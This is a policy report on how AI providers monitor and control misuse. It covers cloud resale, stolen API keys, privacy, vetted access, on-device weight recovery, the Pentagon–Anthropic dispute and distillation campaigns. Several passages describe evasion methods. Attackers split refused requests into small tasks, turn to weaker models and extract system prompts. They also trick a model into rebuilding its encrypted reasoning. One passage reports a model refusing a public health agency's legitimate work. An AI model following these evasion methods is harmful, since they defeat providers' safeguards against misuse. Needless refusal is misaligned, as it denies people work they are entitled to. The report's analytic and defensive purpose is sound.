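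When a cloud company resells a model, the logs may be complete but belong to a company other than the model's developer, as they do on Amazon's Bedrock service. Microsoft's 2025 documentation described similar terms for OpenAI's models on its Azure service. OpenAI could not see customers' prompts, but Microsoft could store them for up to 30 days and have its staff review them. Approved customers could have the storage and human review turned off. Anthropic's models, which became available on Microsoft's service in November 2025, instead ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Microsoft mainly handled access and billing.

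Google's cloud service automatically checks requests to its Gemini models and may log suspicious ones for its staff, though some business customers are exempt. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic advised customers using Claude on Google's service to keep their own logs for at least 30 days, and said that doing so would not give Google or Anthropic access to them. A customer who misused Claude could then hold the fullest record of that misuse.

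Resale therefore splits the evidence of misuse between companies. If a gang uses Claude through both Anthropic's API and Amazon, neither company automatically sees the whole pattern. Resale has one small advantage, which is that a cloud company offering many makers' models could notice a customer taking a refused request from one model to the next, while no single maker could.

### Stolen accounts and harmless-looking requests

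Account checks don't stop someone who uses a real customer's account. The hacktivist in the table worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. Software rotated the keys so that the attacks blended in with the real owners' traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, at the victim's expense. Anthropic found that groups now steal keys in bulk and sell them to unauthorised resellers.

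Resellers also make monitoring harder because many people may use one account. Anthropic found a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one customer produced a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. Searching by account works poorly when an account mixes unrelated users. Other users spread one operation over many accounts. One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to mass-produce fake news.

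Some requests are harmless in themselves. As Henderson and Lemley point out, a phishing email, which tricks people into giving up a password, can look identical to an honest one. The dating apps gave Claude instructions that read like ordinary role-play, and nothing in any one exchange revealed that the person on the other end was paying to talk to what they thought was a human. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to get around European trade controls with price enquiries and supplier searches that any import business might make. (He also asked it to write briefings for his director that explained the evasion quite openly.)

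Splitting up a task often works for the same reason. Claude refused nine of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but its safeguards did less well when the developer split the work into small web development tasks. A provider can catch this only by connecting the separate requests, which requires stored conversations and a way to tell that they belong to one project.

### The privacy objection

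Monitoring on this scale means a company inspects an enormous amount of private information. People ask chatbots about illnesses they have not mentioned to their families, and they paste in contracts, diaries and other people's messages. Almost none of them are doing anything wrong. In the base-rate example, 99 of every 100 conversations a reviewer opened would be innocent, and a disproportionate number of those would probably come from novelists, nurses, security researchers and people in distress.

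Once a company stores conversations, others can demand them. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in their copyright suits. The order lasted until September, and the court later told OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the case. Police, hackers and future governments may also want such logs, and a company cannot guarantee what they will do.

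People also change what they ask when they know someone may be reading. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013, even though reading the articles was legal. Someone who wonders whether a partner's behaviour counts as abuse, or how a banned drug affects the heart, might likewise decide not to ask a hosted model.

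The same provider writes the rules, searches for violations, judges them and enforces its decisions, without a warrant and often with little explanation to the user. Its rules can change with its management or under political pressure. Because skilled attackers use stolen keys and relays, providers most reliably monitor people who make no effort to avoid surveillance.

Anthropic reports that, while investigating competitors that had secretly forwarded their users' requests to Claude, it found names, contact details, company data and live passwords belonging to people who had never chosen to deal with Anthropic. The company presents this as misconduct by the competitors, which it may well be. But it also means that Anthropic's monitoring reached the private data of people who could not have known about it.

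The best answer to the objection is that people outside the conversation have privacy too. Several of the accounts Anthropic banned belonged to operations using Claude to profile Uyghurs, Iranian dissidents and Hong Kong activists. If nobody had monitored those accounts, more of the targets' private lives would have ended up in police files. This justifies investigating suspicious accounts, but not storing everyone's conversations for years. The objection is weak against a classifier that scores a request and then discards it, but much stronger against long storage of unflagged text that any employee, court or intruder might later open.

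### When a provider should tell the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a school before taking her own life, DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its automated systems had flagged conversations that described gun violence scenarios, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic.

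OpenAI confirmed that its staff considered telling the police in June 2025 and decided against it (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a commentary by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, cites reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some wanted to call the police. OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by SeekYourSounds), and the company concluded that the conversations did not meet that standard.

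The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around her ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had made her name public, as CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

Monitoring worked here until OpenAI had to decide whether to alert the police. The classifier flagged the conversations, and the people who read them recognised that something was wrong. It is less certain that a report would have prevented the killings. The police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have led them to look again, or they might only have added it to an existing file.

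OpenAI chose a high threshold because unnecessary police visits can distress young people and their families. An armed visit to someone in a mental health crisis can also end in a death. Many people write violent fiction or say angry things they do not mean, so a lower threshold could lead to many unnecessary visits when a provider has hundreds of millions of users.

Still, imminence seems the wrong test for a chat log. A person who plans an attack for months may never write anything that suggests it will happen soon, and the provider can't monitor them after a ban. Therapists in California have followed a different standard since the *Tarasoff* decision of 1976. They must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. An OpenAI reviewer has only text, though, and doesn't know the user as a therapist knows a patient. A provider could reasonably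 stop requiring imminence and require other evidence, such as a named target or access to a weapon. OpenAI moved in this direction after the shooting, and told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account under its revised rules.

### Stronger models for vetted users

Before anything goes wrong, a provider can also decide who gets a powerful model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and did not release it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to be able to repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

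OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, varies both which models users can access and which requests are refused. Security professionals who prove their identity can get help with work that ChatGPT might otherwise refuse, such as analysing a suspicious program. In April, OpenAI offered its most thoroughly vetted users a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. It warned that customers with zero data retention might face limits on using such models, because OpenAI could not see what those customers did with them.

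These programmes are a version of the structured access that Shevlane proposed in 2022. They address a problem that classifiers handle badly, which is that a request to find the weak point in a bank's login system reads the same whether it comes from the bank or from a thief. Anthropic met a similar problem in biology when it found researchers using Claude to redesign toxins. The work could have led to painkillers or to weapons, and Anthropic's classifier let most of it through by design. Anthropic now believes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

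The early evidence is encouraging but limited. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Mythos or the more widely available Fable models, which have stronger safeguards than its other models. However, Mythos has few users, and a safeguard on one model may move people to another. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, older and weaker models with lighter safeguards, because the classifiers on newer models blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models had helped mainly with clerical tasks, so the classifiers did limit the harm.

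Vetting also gives thieves a reason to target the people who pass it. One Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its API keys, then used similar methods against about 30 other AI companies in four days. He tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Vetting may also shut out honest security researchers who have no employer to vouch for them or who hold a passport from an unsupported country.

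## Models on devices and on customers' own servers

A provider can search for misuse only if requests reach its servers. Requests usually don't reach them when a model runs on a phone or on a bank's own machines. Apple, Google and other makers still ship models that run on such devices.

### Why makers ship models

A model on a phone works without a network connection or a round trip to a data centre. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a page for app developers about the company's phone model, recommends on-device AI where low cost and privacy are the main concerns. On-device AI is cheap because the phone's owner has already paid for the processor, whereas every hosted answer takes up time on a chip that somebody has to rent. This matters for a feature like suggested replies, which a phone might run dozens of times a day for someone who would never pay for it. Privacy also helps sell phones, and Google's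 *About Android AICore* assures owners that these tools are "completely private".

Large organisations often care more about control. Some may not let sensitive records leave the building, and a warship may have no reliable internet connection. An organisation that holds the weights can also keep using the model if the maker raises its prices or stops offering that version through its own service.

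### Apple's and Google's on-device models

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a technical report from Apple, describes an on-device model with about 3 billion weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which would take up 6 gigabytes. Apple trained the model to work with only two bits per weight:

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 0.75 gigabytes.

The same year, Apple (2025) gave app developers direct access to this model through a programming framework.

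Apple built its next generation of models with Google. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, all the new models are distilled from larger Gemini models, meaning they were trained on those models' outputs. One on-device model still has 3 billion weights, but the other, due in fall 2026 for Apple's more powerful devices, has 20 billion. A conventional model of that size would have to fit in working memory, which is scarce on a phone. Apple instead keeps the full model in the slower flash memory that also holds photos and apps, and loads only the parts suited to each request, between 1 and 4 billion weights at a time. Apple's larger models for harder requests run on servers.

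Google introduced Gemini Nano in December 2023 in two sizes, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights. An Android system service called AICore stores and updates the model. The software company NineTwoThree explains that apps send their requests to AICore rather than containing their own copies. Some phones cannot run the model, so developers also have to choose between local, cloud and hybrid versions of a feature. *Gemini Nano on device* (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026) sets out this choice for Android developers.

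The terms for developers protect both the weights and the public. Under Google's *Access to Experiment with Gemini Nano Program Additional Terms of Service*, developers may not try to extract or replicate the weights, build competing models, or use Gemini Nano to power another API. They must also follow Google's list of prohibited uses. Because these terms are a contract, they may not bind someone who copies the weights from a phone without having agreed to them.

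### How often researchers have recovered shipped weights

App makers can encrypt a model so that the stored file is useless without a key. Apple has offered developers a way to do this since 2020. But the phone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the person trying to copy them owns the phone. Some processors have a protected area that the rest of the phone cannot read. Decrypting the weights there is safer, but the area is often too small or too slow for a whole model.

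Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, made the first large study of how well these protections worked. They examined 46,753 popular Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained machine learning models. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all. The researchers then tested apps that did use protection, and recovered the models from 66% of them with fairly simple techniques. If that rate held for all the protected apps, the share of apps with recoverable models would be

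41% + (59% × 66%) ≈ 80%.

Most of the recovered models were commercial products for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards.

Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, tested 1,511 leading apps from Google's store and could take and reuse the models in 1,250 of them, or 83%. Because the two studies used different samples and methods, they cannot show whether protection improved, but they give little sign that it did. Both measured what skilled researchers could do, not how often competitors steal models.

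Neither study tested a large language model built into an operating system. A company like Google can guard such a model more carefully than a small app developer can guard the models in its apps. But after Google put Gemini Nano into test versions of its Chrome browser in 2024, users copied the weights and posted them on Hugging Face.

### Trade secrets and digital locks

Shipping an encrypted file does not immediately destroy a trade secret, because people who hold the file cannot read it. Courts have protected secrets in software that vendors distributed only as object code. But the exception for reverse engineering still applies, and a company that sells millions of phones gives millions of people the chance to reverse engineer the model. In Law360's *Keep It Secret Or Safe?* (2024), Toby Bond, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, recommends patents for anything a competitor could discover from the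 product, and trade secrets for technology that stays on a server. That advice doesn't help with weights shipped to customers, because patents hardly protect weights.

A maker could argue that anyone who reverse engineers a model when the licence forbids it has acquired the secret improperly. A federal court in California rejected this argument in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), holding that breaking such a licence term was not in itself "improper means" under the state's trade secret law. Other courts may disagree, but winning would still be of limited use to the maker once the weights were public.

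The film industry had this problem with DVDs. The discs used a secret encryption system, and every DVD player contained what it needed to unlock them. In October 1999, a program that broke the encryption appeared online. The group that licensed the system used trade secret law to sue people who had posted the program. In 2004, a California appeals court threw out a preliminary order against one of them, largely because the information had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret.

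Film studios did win a parallel case over the same program, under section 1201 of the DMCA. That section forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, or distributing tools for doing so, even if the method of breaking the lock is no longer secret. But the studios plainly owned copyright in the films behind the lock, while a model maker probably has no copyright in its weights.

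In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), Lexmark, a printer company, had sued under section 1201 of the DMCA a firm whose chips let other companies' toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers. The Sixth Circuit observed that if copyright did not protect one of the small programs at issue, the DMCA could not protect it either. By the same reasoning, the DMCA would not protect weights that copyright does not cover, even if they were strongly encrypted.

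A maker might get around this by encrypting the weights together with software that copyright does protect, so that nobody could unlock one without the other. The outcome could depend on whether breaking a lock must have some connection to copyright infringement to violate section 1201, and courts disagree about that. The Federal Circuit required a connection in a 2004 dispute over garage door openers, but the Ninth Circuit refused to require one in *MDY v. Blizzard*. A maker would therefore have a better chance in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, than in a court that followed the Federal Circuit, though a judge might still object to using a few lines of copyrighted code to protect a file that copyright doesn't cover.

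### Why the shipped models are small

Shipped weights are easy to recover and hard to protect in court, but phone hardware is a simpler explanation for why companies put small models on phones and keep their best ones on servers. Even at two bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights would take up 250 gigabytes, while a good phone has perhaps 12 gigabytes of working memory, shared with everything else that is running.

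Hardware, rather than legal risk, appears to limit the size of the models that makers ship on phones. Apple went from 3 billion to 20 billion weights as soon as it found a way to avoid keeping the whole model in working memory, although the law had not become more favorable. Google has even less to lose from a leak of Gemini Nano, because it gives away the weights of its similar Gemma models. NineTwoThree reports that code written for Gemma 4 in a preview of AICore will also run on Gemini Nano 4.

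The law may still affect how carefully makers lock the model file and which terms they attach to it. It could matter more on expensive desktop computers, some of which have enough memory for a very large model. But so few people own these computers that makers would have little reason to sell models for them, even with perfect legal protection.

Companies and governments can afford servers that run the largest models, so hardware limits explain much less about which models they can run themselves. Makers have shipped strong models to these customers, but mostly under signed contracts or on equipment that keeps the model file locked. They might take these precautions to protect trade secrets or only to prevent theft.

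### Isolated networks and confidential computing

Intelligence agencies and armed forces keep their most sensitive work on networks with no connection to the public internet. In 2024, Microsoft installed GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Since 2025, Google has sold servers that run its Gemini models inside a customer's building, including versions that never connect to Google.

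The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Since March 2025, the US military has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, through the systems of contractors and cloud companies. After delivering the model, Anthropic cannot inspect it, change it, shut it down or see what the military asks. A monitoring program gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the program cannot block anything. The usage policy is therefore, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit".

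Confidential computing lets software run on a machine without the machine's owner seeing the data being processed. The model's maker encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer. The customer's server starts an approved program in a protected part of the processor, where the server's own administrators cannot read the memory. The processor produces a signed report that identifies the program. If the report is genuine, the maker releases the decryption key to that program alone. The customer can use the model but has only an encrypted copy of the weights, and the customer's requests can stay hidden from the maker.

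The technique is weakest against someone who can physically tamper with the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported defeating the protection on recent Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a customer with its own server room has. An AI maker would therefore still want a customer it trusts and a contract it can enforce.

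Confidential computing can also make a hosted model as private as one on a phone. Apple runs its larger models on a service called Private Cloud Compute, partly on its own chips and partly on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and states that user data "is never stored or shared with anyone, including Apple". Apple keeps these weights on servers but has no record of requests that it could search for misuse, so a company can keep its weights secret without gaining any oversight of their use.

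### What oversight survives

A model learns in training which requests to refuse, so its refusals come with any copy of the weights. They work fairly well against a phone owner who doesn't know how to alter the file. But the maker has to decide in advance what the model should refuse, without knowing who will ask. Refusing questions about dangerous germs is sensible for most of the public but gets in the way of a disease laboratory's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, used an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

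Local filters can block some of the harmful output that the model's training doesn't prevent. Apple uses separate guardrail models for different languages, and Gemini Nano comes with safety features that block harmful content. A filter on the phone can block an answer without reporting it to the maker, but the user can then keep rephrasing the request, and nobody will notice the pattern or suspend the account.

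Google can replace Gemini Nano on connected phones through AICore, so it can correct a model that turns out to help with something dangerous. On an isolated network, the customer decides whether to replace the model. Anthropic cannot patch an installed copy of Claude. It has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they accept it.

A contract can also give the maker the right to audit the customer's records, as business software licences often do. On a classified network, the maker's auditors would see only what the customer chose to show them. A bank might agree to give them more access, especially if a regulator already requires it to keep records.

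Confidential computing could improve on this. Since the maker releases its key only to a program it has approved, that program could include a misuse classifier that the customer cannot remove. It could send the maker a weekly count of flagged requests without revealing their text. The risk scores in Claude Gov are already similar, but the maker never receives them. Customers would have to agree to these reports, and those most determined to avoid supervision probably wouldn't.

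### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon decided that Anthropic still had too much influence over Claude. Their agreement, worth up to $200 million, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

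Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to comply. When it refused, he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also complained that the company wanted to approve military decisions. He later explained that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to either ban. Michael also wrote in the memo that Anthropic's leadership had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had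 raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The Pentagon's worry was reasonable, because a commander needs to know that a tool will work during an operation, and voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. It is much less clear that Anthropic had the power Michael described. On August 27 the California court found no evidence that the company could reach an installed model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and by then it relied mainly on distrust of Anthropic.

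The court set aside the designation made under one of the two laws, the one that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. It also held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies.

A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, under a broader law from 2018. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Judge Gregory Katsas in the 2–1 majority, had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions"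 but read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive.

Anthropic had told the judges that it had no back door or remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old ones "trapped in amber". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. It had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law.

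Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was about deception and sabotage, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced limits on how customers could use its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Her warning seems right, because every AI maker shapes its model's behaviour through training. Under the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon could treat any of them as a supply chain risk, and a maker's safest course would be to drop its limits on use. Asking a contractor how the military used the model would also look risky, even though a maker without access to the logs has few other ways to find out.

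A presidential memo from June also requires makers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A maker that discovered a dangerous fault in an installed model would need permission to fix it.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case.

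Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

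## Trade secrets and copying through the API, 2024 to 2026

A company that hosts its model can keep the weights secret, but it still has to send answers to paying customers. A rival can collect enough of these answers to train a model that behaves similarly. US courts have not settled whether this is lawful study of a product or theft of a trade secret. Meanwhile, providers have protected themselves by checking customers' identities, looking for suspicious patterns in their requests, and hiding part of their models' output.

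### How a company sells a secret

Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers University, has studied how a company can keep ChatGPT a trade secret while selling it to the public. Her blog post *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025) lists algorithms, code, training data, architecture and weights among the things a company might protect as trade secrets. All of them are easy to keep secret, and the protection can last longer than a patent. A patent would also force the company to disclose its method, and the company would struggle to detect a rival using that method in private. Trade secret law does not require a human creator, so it avoids the doubt about authorship that weakens copyright in weights.

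The owner still has to take reasonable measures to protect the secret. Hrdy reports that courts give companies a lot of credit for technical barriers, such as compiled code and password logins, and for terms of use that restrict what customers may do. But some courts have refused to protect software features that any user could see. Hrdy also doubts that a company has taken reasonable precautions if someone can get the information out of a chatbot with a few simple questions. Trade secret law therefore protects weights on a guarded server well, and much better than anything that appears in the model's answers.

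Providers try to fill this gap with terms that forbid customers to reverse engineer their models or build competing ones. Copyright law may preempt some of these terms, as discussed earlier. A separate question is whether a customer who breaks them has misappropriated a trade secret or only breached a contract. A trade secret claim can bring harsher remedies than a contract claim, and can reach people who never accepted the terms.

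Hrdy argues that breaking such a term is not theft. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats reverse engineering as lawful. According to Rutgers's summary of her view, the federal law overrides any state law that would treat reverse engineering as misappropriation because it breached a clause in standard terms. The California court in *Aqua Connect* reached a similar result under state law. Other courts have held that knowingly breaking a website's terms to get information is improper by definition, so a provider could still win on this point.

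### Insurance quotes and a medical chatbot

In the simplest case of reverse engineering, a company buys a rival's product, takes it apart and builds its own. A customer who pays for an API and studies the answers seems to do much the same. The best precedent for treating this as theft is *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 Eleventh Circuit decision about life insurance.

Compulife kept a database of insurance premiums, and anyone could get individual quotes from it on a public website. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. The court held that taking so many could be improper even though no single quote was secret, because Compulife had invited the public to collect only as many quotes as a person could. It compared the bot to a plane that photographs a secret from above. In 2024, after a second trial, the court upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated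 the database.

Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to someone who harvests a model's answers. There are two difficulties. First, Compulife's quotes came from a stored database, so collecting enough of them amounted to copying the secret. A model has no stored set of answers, so its maker would have to argue that the secret is everything the model has learned and that the answers reveal it. Second, APIs are built for automated requests, so it is hard for a provider to object to a bot simply because it is a bot. The provider would have a stronger objection to false names and stolen payment cards.

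Two lawsuits by OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, could test some of these arguments. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence limited members of the public to two questions a week but gave medical professionals unlimited access if they provided a licence number. It alleged that Pathway used somebody else's number to get this access, then used misleading requests to extract the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. OpenEvidence called these instructions its "crown jewel". It also claimed breach of contract and violations of the federal hacking statute and the DMCA.

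Hrdy, in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, expected the complaint to look strong at first. She thought the alleged impersonation, misleading requests and breach of the terms of use all bore on whether Pathway had used improper means. She did not think the terms placed users under a duty of confidentiality, since nobody had negotiated them. She also asked how many questions it took to extract the instructions, because information that is easy to extract may not qualify as a trade secret. OpenEvidence separately sued Doximity, a network for doctors, which then bought Pathway. By late October 2025, OpenEvidence had dropped its case against Pathway. Its case against Doximity was still pending, and Doximity had asked the court to dismiss it.

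A chatbot can repeat its system prompt, about a page of text, word for word, but it cannot recite its own weights. So even a complete win for OpenEvidence would not settle whether a company may train a model on another model's answers.

### What distillation copies

In 2023, Hrdy asked a conference panel whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several panellists laughed. By early 2025, OpenAI was accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing something close to that through distillation.

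Distillation uses a strong "teacher" model to train a "student". The developer sends the teacher many prompts, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and records its answers, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The student has its own weights, *θ*, and assigns some probability *p* to each of the teacher's answers. Training adjusts *θ* to make this sum as small as possible:

−log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*₁; *θ*) − log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*₂; *θ*) − …

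The sum falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. It does not include the teacher's weights. The student can have a different architecture and be a tenth of the teacher's size, and its weights will not resemble the teacher's even if the two models give similar answers.

ARI's *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft* calls this black-box distillation. In white-box distillation, a developer who has the teacher's weights also trains the student to match the teacher's internal calculations. Keeping the weights on a server prevents the white-box method but leaves the black-box one open. (In 2024, researchers did recover one layer of weights from two older OpenAI models through the API, but a single layer is a small part of a model.)

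A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The student learns the teacher's standards this way without copying its text.

Companies ordinarily use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Providers object when a competitor distils their models without permission. In 2026, Elon Musk testified in a case against OpenAI that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. Tishler points out that a company accused of distillation could offer validation as a defence. Testing a model against a rival's answers and training it on them both involve sending many requests and saving the answers, and the provider cannot see how the answers are then used.

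### 16 million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Together, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was therefore

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account.

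Spread over a month, that is about 22 requests a day, which a programmer could easily send in a morning. The individual requests also looked ordinary. One typical prompt, which a real analyst might have sent, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". It became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

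The companies bought access from unauthorised resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of its other customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. In September, Anthropic reported larger campaigns, including one by Alibaba with over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
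|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 in total |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 a day |
| Moonshot, over ten days of relaying its own customers' requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 a day |

Alibaba's accounts averaged one request every 100 seconds around the clock, which is a lot for a person but not for a programmer running several coding agents. A simple limit on requests would restrict many honest customers and hardly affect Moonshot.

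Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in sync. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Much of this evidence comes from account records, network addresses and timing, which a provider could keep even if it deleted every conversation. But the provider would need the text of the conversations to recognise thousands of versions of the same prompt.

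Anthropic made these attributions, though it says other companies confirmed some of them. On September 8 the National Security Agency and two other US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy. Lawfare reported that the Chinese Embassy had dismissed earlier White House accusations as "pure slander".

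### Hiding the model's reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and distillers want this text most. Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the first scored 80.4% and the second 71.8%, according to 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site.

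Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary and keeps the full reasoning encrypted. Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the API gives the customer a coded reference to it, which the customer sends back with the next request. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Another company tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting reasoning, and then used the successful ones on a large scale.

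In October, Anthropic described three layers of defence against this. The first restricts what customers can do with the coded reference. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after August 31 cannot edit the conversation before the reasoning, which had been a common way to extract it. Older models also cannot read the newer models' reasoning. The second layer is two classifiers that look for extraction attempts, such as requests to translate the reasoning into another language. Anthropic puts their false alarm rate below 0.1%. The third is meant to discourage repeated attempts. Anthropic tightens limits on accounts that keep trying, and since September 24 it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

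Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. It says it gave up meaningful revenue by doing so, because distillers had been paying for trillions of tokens.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that these methods cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. The figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which Anthropic put at 10 to 100 times lower than before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This is good evidence that known methods of extraction stopped working, but weaker evidence about distillation as a whole, because Anthropic can count only the distillers it recognises. If some learned to hide better, the measured total would fall even though they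 were still taking data.

The figure also leaves out the value of ordinary answers and summaries. If the student in Anthropic's experiment had scored 60% before distillation, full reasoning would have raised its score by about 20 points and summaries by about 12. A distiller who got only summaries would then keep more than half the benefit, though the real starting score could make that share larger or smaller.

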